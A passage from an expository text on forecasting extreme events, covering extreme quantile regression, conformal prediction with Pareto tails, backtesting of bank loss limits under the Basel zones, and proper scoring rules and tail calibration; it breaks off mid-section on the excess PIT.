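A single tail fitted to a long record gives the long-run frequency of floods, but not the chance of one tomorrow after a week of rain. Quantile regression lets the forecast depend on conditions such as recent rain. It fits a chosen quantile by penalising errors unequally, so for the 99% quantile, an outcome above the forecast is penalised 99 times as heavily per unit as one below it. This works only where enough outcomes lie beyond the quantile. Without predictors, the estimate cannot exceed the largest observation. Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, show that the resulting bias becomes significant beyond the 99.9% level in samples of 1,000.

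Extreme quantile regression first uses ordinary quantile regression to estimate a moderately high quantile, which serves as a threshold u that varies with conditions. A second model then estimates s and ξ for the excesses over u, also as functions of the conditions, and the formula above gives the extreme quantile. The second model can be a linear function, a set of decision trees or, as in Pasche and Engelke's work, a neural network.

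They used theirs to forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare at Bern, Switzerland, from earlier rainfall and river flows. They trained the network on data for 1930 to 1958 and applied it to the flood of August 2005. On the day before the river first passed its static 100-year level, the forecast probability of passing it was only 2.5%, but that was 920 times the long-run daily value of about 1 in 36,500. A jump this large could be a useful trigger for a warning, but a single flood cannot show whether events given a 2.5% chance happen 2.5% of the time.

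In finance, forecasters often let the tail vary over time by combining a GARCH model with a Pareto tail. They fit the GARCH equation, which updates the variance after each day's return, and divide each past error by the standard deviation the model gave for that day. These standardised errors are much closer to independent draws from one distribution than the raw returns are, so they suit the limit theorem better. The forecasters then fit a generalized Pareto tail to the largest standardised losses and multiply the resulting quantile by tomorrow's forecast standard deviation.

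For example, suppose 5% of standardised losses exceed 1.6, with s = 0.5 and ξ = 0.2. The 99.9% quantile is then 1.6 + 2.97, or about 4.6, compared with 3.1 for a Gaussian. In the simulated market described earlier, which had a long-run variance of 1.5, the 0.1% loss limit would be 5.6 on an average day and 9.0 on the day after a return of −5. With a Gaussian GARCH model, the limits would be 3.8 and 6.1. GARCH with Student-t errors also widens the tail, but its single shape parameter has to fit both the centre and the two tails.

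### Conformal prediction and its limit

Conformal prediction sets intervals from past errors without assuming a distribution for them. The forecaster sets aside n past cases that played no part in fitting the model and gives each a score, such as the outcome minus the forecast. The method assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. For an allowed miss rate α, the forecaster takes the score whose rank from the bottom is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and adds it to the new forecast. With 99 past scores and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest, and the outcome will exceed the resulting limit at most 5% of the time, however poor the model.

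If the miss rate α is below 1/(n + 1), the required rank is n + 1, but there are only n past scores. The new score exceeds all of them with probability 1/(n + 1), and the size of the excess is unknown, so only an infinite limit keeps the guarantee for every possible distribution. A finite one-sided limit with a 0.1% miss rate therefore needs at least 999 past scores.

With 999 scores, the limit is the largest score. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of past scores the forecaster might have drawn. If the scores are independent, the actual miss rate is above 0.1% for 37% of those sets and above 0.3% for 5% of them.

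### Adding a Pareto tail to the scores

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, fill the gap by fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the largest calibration scores and extrapolating to quantiles beyond the largest one. Because a point estimate can be too low, they use the upper end of a confidence interval. For a miss rate of 0.1%, this can be a 99.95% interval for the 99.95% quantile. If the interval has correct coverage, its upper end is at or above the true quantile with a probability of at least 99.95%. When it is, the next score is at or below that upper end at least 99.95% of the time. The overall coverage is therefore at least 0.9995 × 0.9995, or just over 99.9%.

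Simulations of the method used between 1,000 and 10,000 scores and target miss rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. With heavy-tailed errors and correct base forecasts, the most cautious version met its target on average in every setting. Simple point estimates from the Pareto fit fell short when samples were small and the target miss rate was very low. In the hardest setting, with 1,000 scores and a target of 1 in 100,000, the cautious version had numerical problems in 85% of runs, which is unsurprising when only 50 scores determine the tail. When the errors were Gaussian, the cautious version's limits were wider than necessary.

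Pasche and colleagues also applied the method to 38 years of daily flows at Bern. At the 99.99% level, ordinary conformal limits were infinite, while the extended ones were finite and met the target for every base model. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even a perfect 99.99% limit would produce only 1.4 misses on average in 38 years. If misses were independent, a method with twice the intended miss rate would still have one or none nearly a quarter of the time. The test also left out all data after 1999 because of a major shift in the river's behaviour, so it did not include the 2005 flood.

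The extension loses the main attraction of conformal prediction, a guarantee that holds for finite samples without assumptions about the distribution's shape. Pasche and colleagues accept this loss as unavoidable, since no method can bound a quantile beyond the data without further assumptions about the distribution.

### A separate guarantee for each tail

A standard conformal interval controls how often outcomes fall outside it, but not on which side. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, build the interval from separate lower and upper limits, each with its own allowed miss rate. In their test on simulated data with a long lower tail, a standard 90% interval had the right total coverage, but nearly all its misses were on the lower side, where outcomes fell below the limit 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. With separate limits, the miss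 rates were 4.8% below and 4.1% above, and the interval was 15% wider.

They also tested the method on three exchange-traded stock funds, with a target of 10% of returns below the lower limit. Returns fell below that limit too often with both a GARCH model with Student-t errors and standard conformal intervals built on it, while the separate limits came closest to the target. These results are for miss rates of 5% and 10%. The separate limits still become infinite when the allowed rate in either tail is below 1/(n + 1).

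Market data are not exchangeable, so for time series Cuonzo and Deliu use adaptive methods that change the working miss rate after every outcome. In the simplest one, the rate rises by γα after a hit and falls by γ(1 − α) after a miss, where γ is a small step size. The long-run share of misses then approaches α even if the process changes. At extreme levels, however, the forecasts can be useless most of the time even though the long-run miss rate is correct. With α = 0.1% and γ = 0.005, the step size in their simulations, a single miss would take the working rate from 0.1% to −0.4%, and the limit would be infinite for about the next 800 outcomes.

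### Training for tail calibration

Another option is to change how a forecasting model is trained. Most training rewards average accuracy, and few training cases are extreme, so a model can score well even if it forecasts the tail poorly. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration, which is a mismatch between forecasts and outcomes in how often values exceed a high threshold and by how much. Training minimises the usual score plus a constant times this penalty, and a larger constant puts more emphasis on the tail.

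Three models forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations, starting from a set of Met Office simulations. One was a simple linear model and the other two were neural networks, each trained 100 times. The threshold for the tail was 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5% quantile. Without the penalty, the linear model was well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light. One type of network assumed a truncated Gaussian shape, and its 100 versions had almost the same overall accuracy and calibration. Yet some were fairly well calibrated in the tail and others very badly. The versions differed only in the randomness of training, and the usual checks of overall performance could not show which ones to trust for strong winds.

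Wessel and colleagues compared the penalty with a simpler method, which weights the part of the forecast above the threshold more heavily in the usual score. The table shows the average change from ordinary training, with the constant set to 5 in each case.

| Model | Tail miscalibration with the penalty | Overall miscalibration with the penalty | Tail miscalibration with extra weight | Overall miscalibration with extra weight |
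|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, truncated Gaussian | 65% lower | 187% higher | 45% lower | 14% higher |
| Neural network, truncated Gaussian | 2% lower | 16% higher | 49% lower | 10% lower |
| Neural network, no assumed shape | 57% lower | 42% higher | 49% lower | 1% lower |

The 187% is less alarming than it looks, because the linear model had little overall miscalibration to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Still, the simpler remedy seems the better default, because it improved the tail by 45% to 49% for every model and did much less damage elsewhere. Neither result is evidence about a 99.9% interval, because a threshold passed by one observation in 40 is only moderately extreme. Wessel and colleagues write that a lack of data kept them from going higher.

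### Mechanisms absent from the data

All these methods estimate the tail from past outcomes. Engelke and colleagues note that regions without data contain no information unless the analyst adds assumptions. Extreme value theory assumes that the tail continues smoothly in the form it has among the largest observations. This is reasonable if the next extreme will arise in the same way as earlier ones and differ only in being larger.

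Extrapolation fails in the earlier example of Gaussian daily errors with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shock of size 30. Most 250-day records contain no shock, so a Pareto tail fitted to one of them describes only the Gaussian part. With the Gaussian's local shape of −0.20 at the 95% quantile, the fitted tail would end at about 4 and give the shock zero probability. A confidence interval for the shape parameter ξ would not correct this, because it measures the uncertainty from having few draws from one distribution, not the possibility of a second source of extremes. Conformal prediction remains valid on average if shocks are as likely in the past data as in the future, but with 250 scores it cannot give a finite limit at the 0.1% level.

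Similarly, Pasche and Engelke report a structural break in the Aare's flow at Bern in the 1990s, with no clearly defined cause. Forecasters could not have learned from earlier data how large the change would be, and without knowing the cause they have little basis for judging whether another will follow. Evidence about new mechanisms has to come from other sources, such as physical models, engineering inspections or the records of other rivers.

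## Testing tail coverage by counting misses

The simplest way to test a tail limit is to count the misses and compare the total with the number the forecasts implied. The test uses only the limits and the outcomes, so it works for a Gaussian model, a Pareto tail or an expert's judgement. Its weakness is that a good tail limit produces very few misses to count.

### The binomial test

If each of n independent forecasts has probability p of a miss, the number of misses X follows a binomial distribution:

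P(X = k) = [n!/(k!(n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

If a model's 1% loss limit is correct, the number of misses over 250 trading days has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. Such a model has no misses in 8% of years and five or more in 11%, so a year with twice the expected number is only weak evidence against the model.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a likelihood-ratio test. It compares how probable the record is under the stated rate p with how probable it is under the observed rate, p̂ = x/n for x misses:

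LR = 2{x log(p̂/p) + (n − x) log[(1 − p̂)/(1 − p)]}.

The statistic is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they diverge in either direction. In large samples, if the model is correct, the statistic exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. With 250 days and a 1% limit, the statistic is 3.56 for six misses and 5.50 for seven, so the test rejects the model at seven misses but not at six.

It also rejects a model with no misses, because the statistic is then 5.03 (taking 0 log 0 as zero). The true false-alarm rate is therefore about 9.5%, and most false alarms classify a correct model as too cautious. The 5% figure relies on a large-sample approximation, which is inaccurate with only 2.5 expected misses. Anyone concerned only with underestimated risk can avoid the problem by calculating the upper-tail probability directly from the binomial distribution.

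### The Basel zones

A supervisor who rejects models after only a few misses will reject many correct ones, while one who tolerates many misses will accept bad models. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, gives the rates of both errors for 250 independent days and a 1% limit.

| Reject the model at | Correct model rejected | Model with 2% misses accepted | Model with 3% misses accepted | Model with 5% misses accepted |
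|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No single cut-off keeps all the errors low, so the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) uses three zones instead. Up to four misses put a model in the green zone, where the count alone raises no concern. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone (now called amber), where the supervisor presumes a problem unless the bank can show that the model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where a higher capital requirement is almost automatic.

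The yellow zone begins at the lowest number of misses that a correct model stays at or below at least 95% of the time. That share includes the times when the model has exactly that many misses, so a correct model lands in the yellow or red zone 10.8% of the time rather than 5%. The Committee accepts some of these false alarms to keep banks' incentives right, though it writes that it has "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck".

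The Committee understates the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone, which it describes as small. The chance is small for models with miss rates of 4% or 5%, but a model with twice the stated miss rate falls in the green zone 44% of the time. If returns are Gaussian, that model's loss limit is 12% too low, and the limit is about 20% too low for a model with three times the stated rate. The shortfall is larger with heavy tails.

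Five misses also do not make it probable that a model is bad. They occur in 6.7% of years if the true rate is 1% and in 17.7% if it is 2%. A supervisor who initially believed that one model in ten had the 2% rate and the rest were correct should raise that probability only to 23%. The presumption against the bank is therefore more a policy choice than a statistical conclusion.

Individual trading desks face a looser test. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a desk must stop using its own model for capital requirements if it has more than 12 misses of its 1% limit, or more than 30 of its 2.5% limit, in 12 months. A desk that actually missed its 1% limit 5% of the time would still have no more than 12 misses in 52% of years.

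### Expected misses and statistical power

A test's power is its chance of rejecting a model that is in fact wrong. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, cites Kupiec's result that one year of data exposes a 3% miss rate behind a 1% limit about 65% of the time, and two years about 90%. (Campbell gives the one-year cut-off as eight misses, but the binomial distribution yields 65% with a cut-off of seven.)

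The test's ability to detect a bad model depends mostly on the expected number of misses rather than the number of forecasts. When a correct model would have ten misses on average, rejecting at 16 or more gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% and detects a doubled miss rate 84% of the time. An average of ten misses requires 1,000 forecasts for a 1% limit and 10,000, or 40 years of trading days, for a 0.1% limit. In a single year, a correct 0.1% limit has 0.25 expected misses. A supervisor who rejects at two or more misses that year would wrongly reject 2.6% of correct models and detect a tripled miss rate only 17% of the time.

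Counting misses at several levels together uses more of the data. Campbell simulated a year of returns with changing variance and sorted them into four bins by where they fell in the model's forecast distribution (the worst 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 10%, and above 10%). Pearson's chi-squared test on the four counts rejected a constant-variance Gaussian model 33% of the time, while Kupiec's test at the 1% level rejected it 26% of the time. The extra power comes from more ordinary losses, so the combined test adds little if the model gets those right, for example if it is correct at 5% but wrong at 0.1%.

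### Misses that cluster

A correct one-day-ahead forecast already accounts for yesterday's result, so a miss yesterday should not change the chance of a miss today. Christoffersen tests this by sorting pairs of consecutive days into a two-by-two table by whether each day was a miss. Let π₁ be the miss rate on days after a miss and π₀ the miss rate on other days. The statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using these two rates instead of one overall rate, again with a large-sample cut-off of 3.84. Adding it to Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of rate and clustering, with a cut-off of 5.99.

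Suppose a bank has four misses in a year, all on consecutive days. Kupiec's statistic is 0.77 and the model stays in the green zone, but the clustering statistic is 23.5. Now suppose the bank has eight misses spread evenly over the year. Kupiec's statistic is 7.7 and the clustering statistic is 0.5, so the model fails Kupiec's test but passes the clustering test. Campbell argues that the four misses in a row may be more worrying, because a bank can find it harder to recover from a string of large losses than from a greater number spread out over time.

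At a 1% limit, a single pair of misses on consecutive days is enough for the clustering test to reject independence in a year with two to four misses, because independent misses would produce only 0.025 such pairs a year on average. The test also compares only neighbouring days, so it cannot detect misses that tend to recur a week apart. A later test by Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier uses the waiting times between misses instead. Campbell reports that it detected a faulty model 46% of the time in a setting where the two-by-two test did so 28% of the time.

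Lopez measured the power of these tests in the simulated market described earlier. The fixed-variance Gaussian model's misses cluster in turbulent periods, but over 250 days the rate test rejected it only 21% of the time and the joint test only 25%. Both tests did best against an overly cautious GARCH model with Student-t errors, which they rejected 82% and 92% of the time. A bank could therefore be more likely to pass with a model that fails in a crisis than with one that sets its limits too wide.

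### The rule of three

A record with no misses still puts an upper bound on the miss rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent forecasts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −3.0. Since log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper bound is p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 30 operations without the complication, the upper bound on its risk is still about 10%.

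Supporting a claim that misses occur at most once in 1,000 forecasts therefore takes about 3,000 forecasts without a miss, or 12 years of trading days. One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 forecasts, and two raise it to 6,300. A limit with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have no misses in 3,000 forecasts only 5% of the time. Even a limit with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would have at least one miss about a quarter of the time.

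Using the upper bound as a best estimate can distort decisions. Suppose a machine has ten parts, any of which can stop it, and 3,000 trials of the whole machine produce no failures. Each part's failure rate then has an upper bound of 0.1%. Adding these bounds gives 1% for the machine, although the same trials bound the machine's failure rate at 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism can compound in this way.

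*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian estimate that uses all the available information and keeps the full range of uncertainty, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is sensible when prior knowledge exists, such as the failure record of a similar machine. Without it, the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of prior. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives a mean failure probability of 1 in 3,002, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 6,002.

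### Dependence and pooling

These calculations assume that misses are independent. If misses instead come in runs of five, with one run every two years on average, the long-run rate is still 1% of trading days. But 39% of years will have at least five misses, compared with 11% under independence, and 61% will have none. The usual test will therefore raise too many alarms, and in most years it will make the risk look lower than it is. The Basle Committee recognised in 1996 that a sudden change in markets could cause ten misses by itself, and it allowed supervisors to treat such a case differently, though only in extraordinary circumstances.

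Correct one-day-ahead limits have independent misses even when persistent volatility makes the outcomes dependent, because the limits widen when volatility rises. Misses can be dependent, however, when forecasts overlap in time. Ten-day forecasts issued every trading day cover most of the same days as their neighbours, and a year contains only 25 that do not overlap.

The obvious way to get more misses is to pool forecasts for many places or institutions. Forty banks provide 10,000 daily forecasts in a year, enough for ten expected misses of a 0.1% limit. However, the banks face the same markets on the same days. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, if the misses of any two forecasts have correlation ρ, then m forecasts for the same day are worth roughly

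m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 120 weather stations and a correlation of 0.1, a day's forecasts are worth about nine, so collecting the equivalent of 3,000 takes some 320 days instead of 25. Adding stations can never bring the figure above ten a day.

This conversion is a guide to the spread of the count, but it can mislead when the record contains no misses. Suppose 100 banks go 30 days without a miss. The rule of three applied to 3,000 forecasts gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. But if the banks would miss only together, in a market crash, there have been 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%. The right bound depends on the correlation between extreme errors, which cannot be estimated from a record with no extremes.

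Pooling also tests only the average miss rate. If half the banks have a true rate of 0.02% and half 0.18%, the pooled rate is 0.1% even though every bank's limit is wrong. Testing groups separately, as Valentin recommends for forecasts with different stated uncertainty, loses much of the sample size gained by pooling. If a year of daily forecasts is split into five equal groups, each has 73 forecasts and an expected 0.07 misses of a 99.9% interval.

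### Valentin's recipes for safety-critical systems

Valentin's 2026 paper organises such checks for engineers who approve or reject forecasting systems, such as one that estimates a robot's position. Each check combines four choices: the form of the forecast, the measure of mismatch, what counts as acceptable, and whether to test once or continuously. The result is a pass or a fail, with a controlled rate of false alarms.

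Two of the options determine what counts as acceptable. A one-sided test rejects only intervals that are too narrow, since wide ones are inefficient but not dangerous. A tolerance, typically one to five percentage points, keeps the test from rejecting a model for a trivial fault when the sample is large. In the earlier temperature example, a test of coverage at 18 levels rejected the Gaussian forecaster with no tolerance and passed it with a tolerance of two points.

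These settings are too loose for the far tail. A two-point tolerance on a 99.9% interval allows a true coverage of 97.9%, or 21 times the stated miss rate. Valentin's preferred one-sided test checks all levels together and fails if observed coverage at any level is more than √(log(1/α)/(2N)) below the stated level, where α is the false-alarm rate and N the number of forecasts. For a year of daily forecasts and α = 5%, this allows a shortfall of 6.4 percentage points, so a forecaster could miss the 99.9% interval 23 times, against an expected 0.4, and still pass. An engineer who cares about that interval should test it separately and set the tolerance as a multiple of the stated miss rate.

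For continuous monitoring, Valentin uses an e-value, a running score of evidence against the forecaster. The score starts at 1, and after every forecast the monitor multiplies it by the probability of the result (hit or miss) under a chosen overconfident alternative, divided by its probability under the stated miss rate. If the forecasts are correct, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so engineers can check it after every forecast without raising the false-alarm rate. The forecasts need not be independent, as long as each has the stated miss rate given everything that came before.

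Valentin tried the monitor on a simulated robot whose location software ignored a steady drift, checking 90% intervals over 500 steps. Out of 20 runs at each drift level, the monitor raised an alarm in none at half the baseline drift, 3 at the baseline and 9 at double the baseline. At the 99.9% level, the choice of alternative miss rate matters a great deal. If the alternative is 1%, each miss multiplies the score by 10 and each hit multiplies it by 0.991, so two misses in the first 170 forecasts trigger an alarm. But if the true miss rate is 0.3%, three times the stated rate, the score tends to shrink and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

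When a model fails the test, Valentin recommends increasing all its predicted variances until it passes. This corrects the width of the intervals but not the shape of the tail.

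## Scoring forecasts of extremes and checking tail calibration

A count of misses does not distinguish an outcome just beyond a 99% limit from one ten times as far out. A full predictive distribution allows closer checks because it also gives probabilities for how far beyond the limit an outcome may fall. Forecasters usually check such distributions with a histogram and use a score to compare them, but both mostly reflect ordinary outcomes.

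### The PIT histogram

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is F(y), the probability the forecast gave to values of y or lower. If a forecast gave a 70% chance of a high of 21°C or lower, and the high was 21°C, the PIT is 0.7. When forecasts are calibrated, outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution one time in ten, so a histogram of many PIT values should be flat. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a U-shaped histogram means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump means that they are too wide, and a lopsided histogram indicates bias.

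Many weather forecasts are ensembles, sets of simulated outcomes whose spread represents the uncertainty. Forecasters plot a histogram of where each observation ranks among the ensemble's members. If a 51-member ensemble is calibrated, the observation should exceed every member one time in 52, or 1.9% of the time. The histogram does not show how far the observation lies above the highest member.

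A humped histogram is usually read as a sign that the forecast intervals are too wide, but when the distribution has the wrong shape, the most extreme intervals can be too narrow. The earlier forecaster assumes Gaussian errors when the true errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. In a ten-bin histogram, the two central bins each hold about 15% of outcomes and the two outermost bins each hold 5.7%, so the forecaster would conclude from the clear hump that the intervals are too wide. An 80% interval is too wide, but errors beyond 3.29σ occur 11 times as often as forecast. The histogram hides this excess because the outermost bins also include moderately large errors, which fall short of the forecast by a much larger amount. Reducing σ to flatten the histogram would make the forecast underestimate the frequency of extreme errors even more.

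A forecast can have a perfectly flat PIT histogram and still have a badly calibrated tail. In an example by Allen and colleagues, the outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The forecaster issues either a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 or one from 0 to 2, chosen at random with equal probability. The PIT is then (1 + y)/2 or y/2, which makes it exactly uniform overall. The true chance of an outcome above 0.99 is 1%, but the forecast chance is either 0.5% or 50.5%, which averages 25.5%.

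A correction based on the whole PIT histogram cannot repair errors that cancel out in it, because the histogram is already flat. In *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) simulated two groups of forecasts that gave the right chance of crossing a threshold but had opposite errors, which cancelled out in the pooled histogram. After a standard correction of the PIT values, the average calibration error above the threshold was 6.5 percentage points. Correcting the forecasts separately above the threshold reduced it to 3.6 percentage points.

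### The Brier score and the CRPS

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, here a penalty, so lower is better. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. The Brier score applies to a single threshold z:

Brier score = (F(z) − I)²,

where I is 1 if the outcome is z or lower and 0 if it is higher. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of exceeding z is penalised 0.01 if the outcome stays below z and 0.81 if it does not.

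The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds. It has the units of the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error. To emphasise extremes, a forecaster can multiply the Brier score at each threshold by a weight w(z) before integrating, which gives the threshold-weighted CRPS:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − I)² dz.

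A common choice sets w(z) to 1 above some high threshold and 0 below it.

For example, suppose a town has a 60% chance of no rain, a 30% chance of 10 mm and a 10% chance of 30 mm. Anna forecasts chances of 40%, 50% and 10% for these outcomes, and Ben forecasts 60%, 39% and 1%. On a dry day, Anna's squared error is 0.6² at every threshold from 0 to 10 mm and 0.1² from 10 to 30 mm, so her CRPS is 0.36 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 3.8 mm.

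| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS if no rain falls | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| CRPS if 10 mm falls | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| CRPS if 30 mm falls | 17.8 | 23.2 |
| Average CRPS | 4.60 | 4.36 |
| Average threshold-weighted CRPS, above 20 mm only | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Ben gives heavy rain a tenth of the probability it should have, but his average CRPS is better than Anna's because he is right about whether there will be no rain or a little, and such days are more common. Anna does better on the weighted score, which ignores everything below 20 mm.

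The rarer an event is, the less the Brier score penalizes a forecaster for misjudging its probability by a given factor. If the true probability is p, a forecast of q raises the expected score by (q − p)² over a forecast of p. For a flood with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 worsens the expected score by less than 0.1%. The expected difference in average score between this forecaster and a correct one reaches twice its standard error only after about 20,000 independent forecasts, with about 20 floods among them.

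### The forecaster's dilemma

Ordinary days dominate the average score, but scoring forecasters only on days with extreme events can favor those who always predict an extreme. In the rain example, a third forecaster who predicts 30 mm every day has a perfect CRPS of 0 on the days when 30 mm falls, while a forecaster who gives the true probabilities scores 19.8 on those days. Over all days, the third forecaster averages 24 and the one who gives the true probabilities averages 4.2.

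*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that this selection can discredit even an ideal forecaster. In its simulation, the outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and Gaussian noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and the noise variance. The unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, a standard Gaussian. The extremist has the same knowledge as the perfect forecaster but shifts every forecast up by 2.5. The outcome exceeds 1.64 in 5% of cases.

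| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only cases with outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS above 1.64, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores better when only extreme outcomes count, because an extreme outcome is usually partly due to chance. When the outcome is 2, μ averages only 0.67, so the centre of the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high. The perfect forecaster is unbiased over all cases and over all cases with a given forecast, but not over cases selected by their outcome. The problem is worst when events are hard to predict. If μ explained nearly all the variation, the perfect forecaster would score better on the extreme cases too.

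Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome generally makes it improper. If the true density is g(y) and the weight is w(y), a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y). When only outcomes above a threshold count, the forecaster does best by saying that an extreme is certain. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this because it weights thresholds rather than outcomes. It still scores the forecast when no extreme occurs, so false alarms worsen the score.

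Lerch and colleagues found the same distortion in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only quarters with inflation above a high threshold, roughly a tenth of the total, all four of their models appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. When they scored all quarters, all four models did better at the shorter horizon on both scores.

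People outside statistics also select forecasts for scrutiny once a disaster has happened. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though they were later acquitted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe have an incentive to exaggerate its probability, because nobody checks their false alarms.

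### Weighted scores when the data run out

At very high thresholds, the threshold-weighted CRPS can stop depending on the data. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold r, the score reduces to the integral of (1 − F(z))² above r, so the forecast that assigns the least probability to extremes scores best.

Lerch and colleagues showed this with samples of 100 outcomes whose upper half followed a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. They compared a Gaussian forecast with an equal mixture of the Gaussian and the true distribution. The mixture has the better expected score under any proper scoring rule, but as the threshold rose, their test favored it less often and the Gaussian more often. At a threshold of 4, about 44% of such samples contain no exceedance. In all of those, the Gaussian gets the better weighted score, although it understates the probability of an exceedance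 by a factor of about 250.

Weighting also discards information. Lerch and colleagues compared a true Gaussian with a Student-t alternative and found that, at extreme thresholds, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score (the negative log of the forecast density at the outcome) had much more power than tests based on weighted scores. This fits the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the likelihood of all the data. Weighted scores are therefore most useful when forecasters disagree about ordinary outcomes in ways that do not matter to the user, as Anna and Ben do.

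### Why no score can identify the tail

More data would solve the sampling problem, but not a limitation of proper scoring rules themselves. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, for any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

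The proof mixes the true distribution G with a small share λ of a distribution H that has a heavier tail. Call the mixture M, and write S(M, G) for the expected score of forecast M when outcomes follow G. If outcomes came from M, then M would do at least as well as G, because the score is proper. Splitting those outcomes into the share from G and the share from H gives

(1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, H) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, H).

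Propriety also means that S(M, H) is at least S(H, H). Substituting and rearranging,

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The last bracket is a fixed number, so the penalty for forecasting M shrinks to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, nearly all of M's probability far enough into the tail comes from H, and the ratio of M's tail probability to the true one grows without limit.

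For example, let G be a standard Gaussian and H the Student-t with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. With λ = 1%, the mixture makes outcomes beyond 5σ about 57 times too likely but worsens the expected CRPS by only about two parts in a million. The mixture also has the Student-t's shape parameter, ξ = 1/3, instead of the Gaussian's ξ = 0. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, for similar reasons, no scoring function can reliably reward a truthful report of a heavy-tailed distribution's shape parameter.

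Using many scores does not help. Allen and colleagues prove that if a collection of proper scores always scored forecasts with too heavy a tail worse than the true distribution by at least a fixed margin, it would also give unlimited penalties when the heavier-tailed distribution was the truth and the lighter-tailed one was the forecast. Such a collection could be used to distinguish a correct tail from an incorrect one, but not to usefully rank two forecasters who were both wrong.

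The impossibility result matters less for a bank's loss limit than for an estimate of a one-in-a-million event. With the 1% mixture, 0.11% of outcomes fall outside the 99.9% interval instead of 0.10%. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that high quantiles can still be scored, and so can expected shortfall (the average loss beyond a quantile) if it is scored together with that quantile. The result concerns the tail's behaviour in the limit, which analysts mainly use to extrapolate.

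### Occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues propose checking tail calibration directly instead of scoring the tail. They test whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast, and whether the excesses are as large as forecast.

The occurrence ratio is the number of observed exceedances divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio of 2 means that exceedances were twice as common as forecast. To check severity, each outcome above t is assigned an excess PIT:

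excess PIT = [F(y) − F(t)]/[1 − F(t)].

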